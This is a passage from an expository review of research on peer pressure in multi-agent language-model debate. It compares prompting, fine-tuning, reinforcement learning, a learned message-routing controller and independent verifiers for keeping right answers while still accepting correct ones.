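Hussain and Nielbo measured both resistance and receptivity for six remedies on their 23 open-weight models. Four remedies came from earlier research, and the other two, Anchored Reconsideration and Reasoning First, are their own. The table gives average results on MMLU. The last column averages the resistance and receptivity rates to show the share of final answers that would be right if a model met wrong and right peers equally often. A model that always kept its answer would score 50%, as would one that always switched to its peers' answer.

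| Remedy | Change to the prompt | Resistance | Receptivity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74.9% | 59.6% | 67.3% |
| Devil's Advocate | One of the four peers gives a different, wrong answer | 76.4% | 55.9% | 66.2% |
| Question Distillation | Focus on the question and ignore how peers framed their answers | 80.0% | 53.8% | 66.9% |
| Empowered Persona | You are a confident, independent expert | 79.4% | 50.1% | 64.8% |
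| Anchored Reconsideration | Change your answer only for a specific reason | 79.8% | 48.9% | 64.4% |
| Reflection | Reconsider the question on its merits | 82.8% | 44.3% | 63.6% |
| Reasoning First | Work through the question before answering | 77.5% | 61.8% | 69.7% |

All the remedies except Reasoning First lowered receptivity by more than they raised resistance. Reflection raised resistance by 7.9 points and lowered receptivity by 15.3. It would therefore raise accuracy only if wrong peers contradicted right answers at least about twice as often as right peers contradicted wrong ones.

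On a graph of resistance against receptivity, the untreated models and these five remedies lie close to a downward-sloping straight line, which Hussain and Nielbo call a frontier (R² was 0.80 to 0.90 on the three datasets). They argue that an instruction can make a model favour its own answer, but the model will do this against right and wrong peers alike, because the two look the same in the prompt. They wrote Anchored Reconsideration to avoid this problem, but it also fell close to the line.

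The test may be unfair to Reflection and Anchored Reconsideration, because the models had to reply with just an option letter and could not write out a reason. Hussain and Nielbo also used only one wording of each prompt. The general pattern is still convincing, since the trade-off appeared within 22 of the 23 models on MMLU and within all of them on GPQA and SimpleQA.

Adding a dissenter helped only when the dissenter was right, which a designer who doesn't know the answer can't ensure. When one of four wrong peers gave the right answer instead, models adopted the wrong answer less often: the rate fell from 22.8% to 15.3% on MMLU and from 71.0% to 54.9% on SimpleQA. The Devil's Advocate, who gave another wrong answer, made 14 of the 23 models less resistant on MMLU.

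### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning First was the only remedy that raised both resistance and receptivity, though neither increase was statistically significant on MMLU as a whole. The gains came from 20 subjects, such as mathematics, physics and formal logic, in which a model can usually work out the answer. In these subjects, resistance rose from 70.7% to 77.9% and receptivity from 62.9% to 72.5%. Neither rate changed much in the other 37 subjects, which mostly test recall.

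On GPQA and SimpleQA, reasoning raised resistance by 4.7 and 5.9 points but lowered receptivity by 10.0 and 7.3, much as the other prompts did. Hussain and Nielbo say this is because SimpleQA answers can't be derived and the GPQA problems were too hard for most of these models. On this view, reasoning helps when it gives the model evidence that doesn't come from its peers.

They divided the MMLU subjects after seeing the pattern, which could have biased the division, but a rater who knew nothing about the study classified 56 of the 57 subjects the same way. A bigger problem is that the models' answers without peers, which determined what counted as keeping or correcting an answer, came from prompts that left no room for reasoning. Some of the apparent receptivity on mathematics may therefore be due to reasoning rather than to peers. Testing the models with reasoning but no peers would show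 how much.

### Choosing which agents to protect

Prompting agents to think independently might do less damage if only those at risk of a harmful change received the prompt. Hao and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o. They prompted the agent to re-evaluate the question first, and to change its answer only if it could find a concrete reason why that answer was wrong and another was better.

The first test used the answer key and the reflection control to select 1,466 cases in which an agent had started with the right answer and kept it without peers. A statistical model ranked these cases by the risk that the agent would adopt a wrong answer from its peers. In the 294 cases with the highest risk, the prompt reduced the rate of switching to a wrong answer from 52.7% to 39.1% and raised accuracy from 42.5% to 57.1%. It brought no significant benefit in 294 random cases or in the 294 with the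 lowest risk.

Every agent in this test began with the right answer, so there were no helpful corrections for the prompt to prevent. Even an instruction never to change an answer would have looked effective.

The second test used only information available without an answer key, such as how many peers agreed with the agent and how probable its answer was. Given one agent that adopted a peer's answer and one that didn't, the resulting score ranked the first higher about 80% of the time. A version built to predict harmful changes ranked pairs correctly only 66% of the time, where chance is 50%.

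Hao and colleagues then used the prompt in the 20% of the 5,200 cases where an agent seemed most likely to adopt a peer's answer.

| Outcome | Change with the prompt | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Right to wrong | −1.4 points | −2.8 to −0.1 |
| Wrong to right | −2.1 points | −4.3 to 0.0 |
| Wrong to another wrong answer | −5.5 points | −8.2 to −2.8 |
| Accuracy | −0.8 points | −3.5 to +2.0 |

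The prompt made agents less likely to adopt any peer's answer, but no better at choosing which ones to adopt. About 60% of the changes it prevented were from one wrong answer to another, which would have affected agreement but not accuracy. The 1.4-point fall is not directly comparable with the earlier 13.6, because this group also included agents that began with a wrong answer and so had no right answer to lose.

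### Training with correct answers

Training can use known correct answers that the model won't need afterward. Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, compared prompting with two kinds of training on five Qwen and Llama models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters. Their benchmark, KAIROS, simulates a quiz. A model first answers a question alone, then sees four earlier rounds and the current answers of three to six scripted peers. Each peer repeats the model's answer or gives a different one, and peers vary in how often they agreed with the model in the earlier rounds.

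In supervised fine-tuning, the models learned to reproduce correct answers to quiz questions. In reinforcement learning, they wrote several responses to each question, and training favoured those that ended in the right answer. Song and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with and without peers' answers in the training prompts. The table shows per-dataset results averaged over the five models and nine test datasets.

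| Remedy | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with peers | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 51.2% | 3.8 points |
| Prompt for confidence and autonomy | 59.9% | 52.4% | 7.5 points |
| Prompt to reflect on and revise the answer | 55.0% | 48.2% | 6.8 points |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 53.2% | 44.2% | 9.0 points |
| Reinforcement learning without peers | 67.0% | 56.7% | 10.3 points |
| Reinforcement learning with peers | 65.6% | 60.7% | 4.9 points |

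Supervised fine-tuning made the models more likely to follow their peers. The share of right answers they kept fell by 16.3 points, while the share of wrong answers they corrected rose by 6.6 points. After fine-tuning, Llama3.2-3B corrected 94.5% of its wrong answers when peers offered the right one, up from 44.1%. But when peers offered a plausible wrong answer, the fine-tuned models often did worse than before. The models seem to have learned to copy their peers, even though the training had shown them the correct answers.

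Reinforcement learning improved accuracy whether or not peers were present. Much of this gain comes from better problem-solving, since accuracy rose by more than 10 points even when the models answered alone. The training also taught the models to reason before answering, whereas the standard prompt asked the untrained models for only an answer. The best evidence of better judgement about peers comes from comparing reinforcement learning with and without peers. Including peers in the training lowered accuracy by 1.4 points when the models answered alone but raised it by 4.0 points when peers were present.

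The models trained with reinforcement learning kept right answers about as often as untrained models and corrected more wrong ones. But some of these corrections may not have come from peers, because Song and colleagues ran no reflection control and counted every wrong answer that became right, even if no peer had suggested the right one.

### Controlling who reads whom

A system can also limit harmful influence by not delivering some messages. In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) built a controller called DEAR that compares the agents' conclusions and reasoning after each round. It then selects which agents' responses each agent reads next and how much randomness to use in sampling that agent's tokens. They trained the controller to increase the number of correct final answers, without changing the language models. Once trained, the controller doesn't need an answer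 key.

The table shows results for three copies of Qwen3-8B, first in ordinary debate and then with the controller. A minority here is one agent facing two that agree.

| Dataset | Right minority joined a wrong majority | Wrong minority joined a right majority | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43.3% → 12.5% | 65.2% → 84.2% | 93.5% → 94.0% |
| MATH-500 | 51.4% → 18.3% | 73.9% → 82.5% | 76.3% → 85.0% |
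| ARC-Challenge | 22.5% → 14.2% | 74.5% → 94.5% | 90.0% → 93.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 41.7% → 18.3% | 79.3% → 86.7% | 68.8% → 80.8% |

The controller reduced harmful changes and increased helpful ones on all four datasets, whereas a general reduction in influence would have reduced both. It also did better than a simple majority vote, which was right 74.0% of the time on both MATH-500 and TruthfulQA.

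It is not obvious how the controller does this. If two agents answer B and one answers C, the pattern of agreement is the same whichever answer is right. The controller may have learned that agents that agree on a right answer tend to reason more alike than agents that agree on a wrong one. It could also distinguish the agents, and each had a different role, such as eliminating wrong options, so it may have learned which roles were more reliable. But roles can't explain the whole improvement, because the controller still raised accuracy on GPQA-Diamond from 40.0% to 50.7% with no roles assigned.

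The controller's training partly carried over to other subjects. After training on school mathematics, the controller raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 72.0% to 76.0%, compared with 83.5% after training on science questions.

The rates for minority agents are less certain than the accuracy figures. Each comes from a test of about 400 questions, and probably from only a few of them, since one right agent will rarely face two peers with the same wrong answer on an easy dataset such as GSM8K. Wu and colleagues give no margins of error for these rates. An agent might also reach the majority's answer by solving the problem again, particularly since the controller changed the randomness of the agent's responses. A useful comparison would deliver the same number of messages but choose them at random.

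### How good an independent check must be

Hao and colleagues conclude that practical use would require a verifier or some other signal of correctness. Hussain and Nielbo predict that looking up a source or using a software tool would raise both resistance and receptivity, even where reasoning fails, but have not tested this. On a programming task, for example, an agent could run the same tests on its own code and its peer's, then keep whichever passed.

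Such a check would not have to be perfect. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, either the model or its unanimous peers had the right answer. If both cases were equally common, the untreated models would end with the right answer 67.3% of the time on MMLU, 55.6% on GPQA and 56.1% on SimpleQA. A check that chose between the two answers would only have to beat those figures, which on GPQA and SimpleQA are not far above the 50% expected by chance.

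A check is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the agents. Another copy of the same model might accept a wrong answer for the same reason its peers gave it, whereas a calculator's output or a program's test results would not depend on the model's own reasoning. When no such check is available, a designer who prompts agents to be independent has to decide whether it is worse for them to abandon a right answer or to reject a correction.
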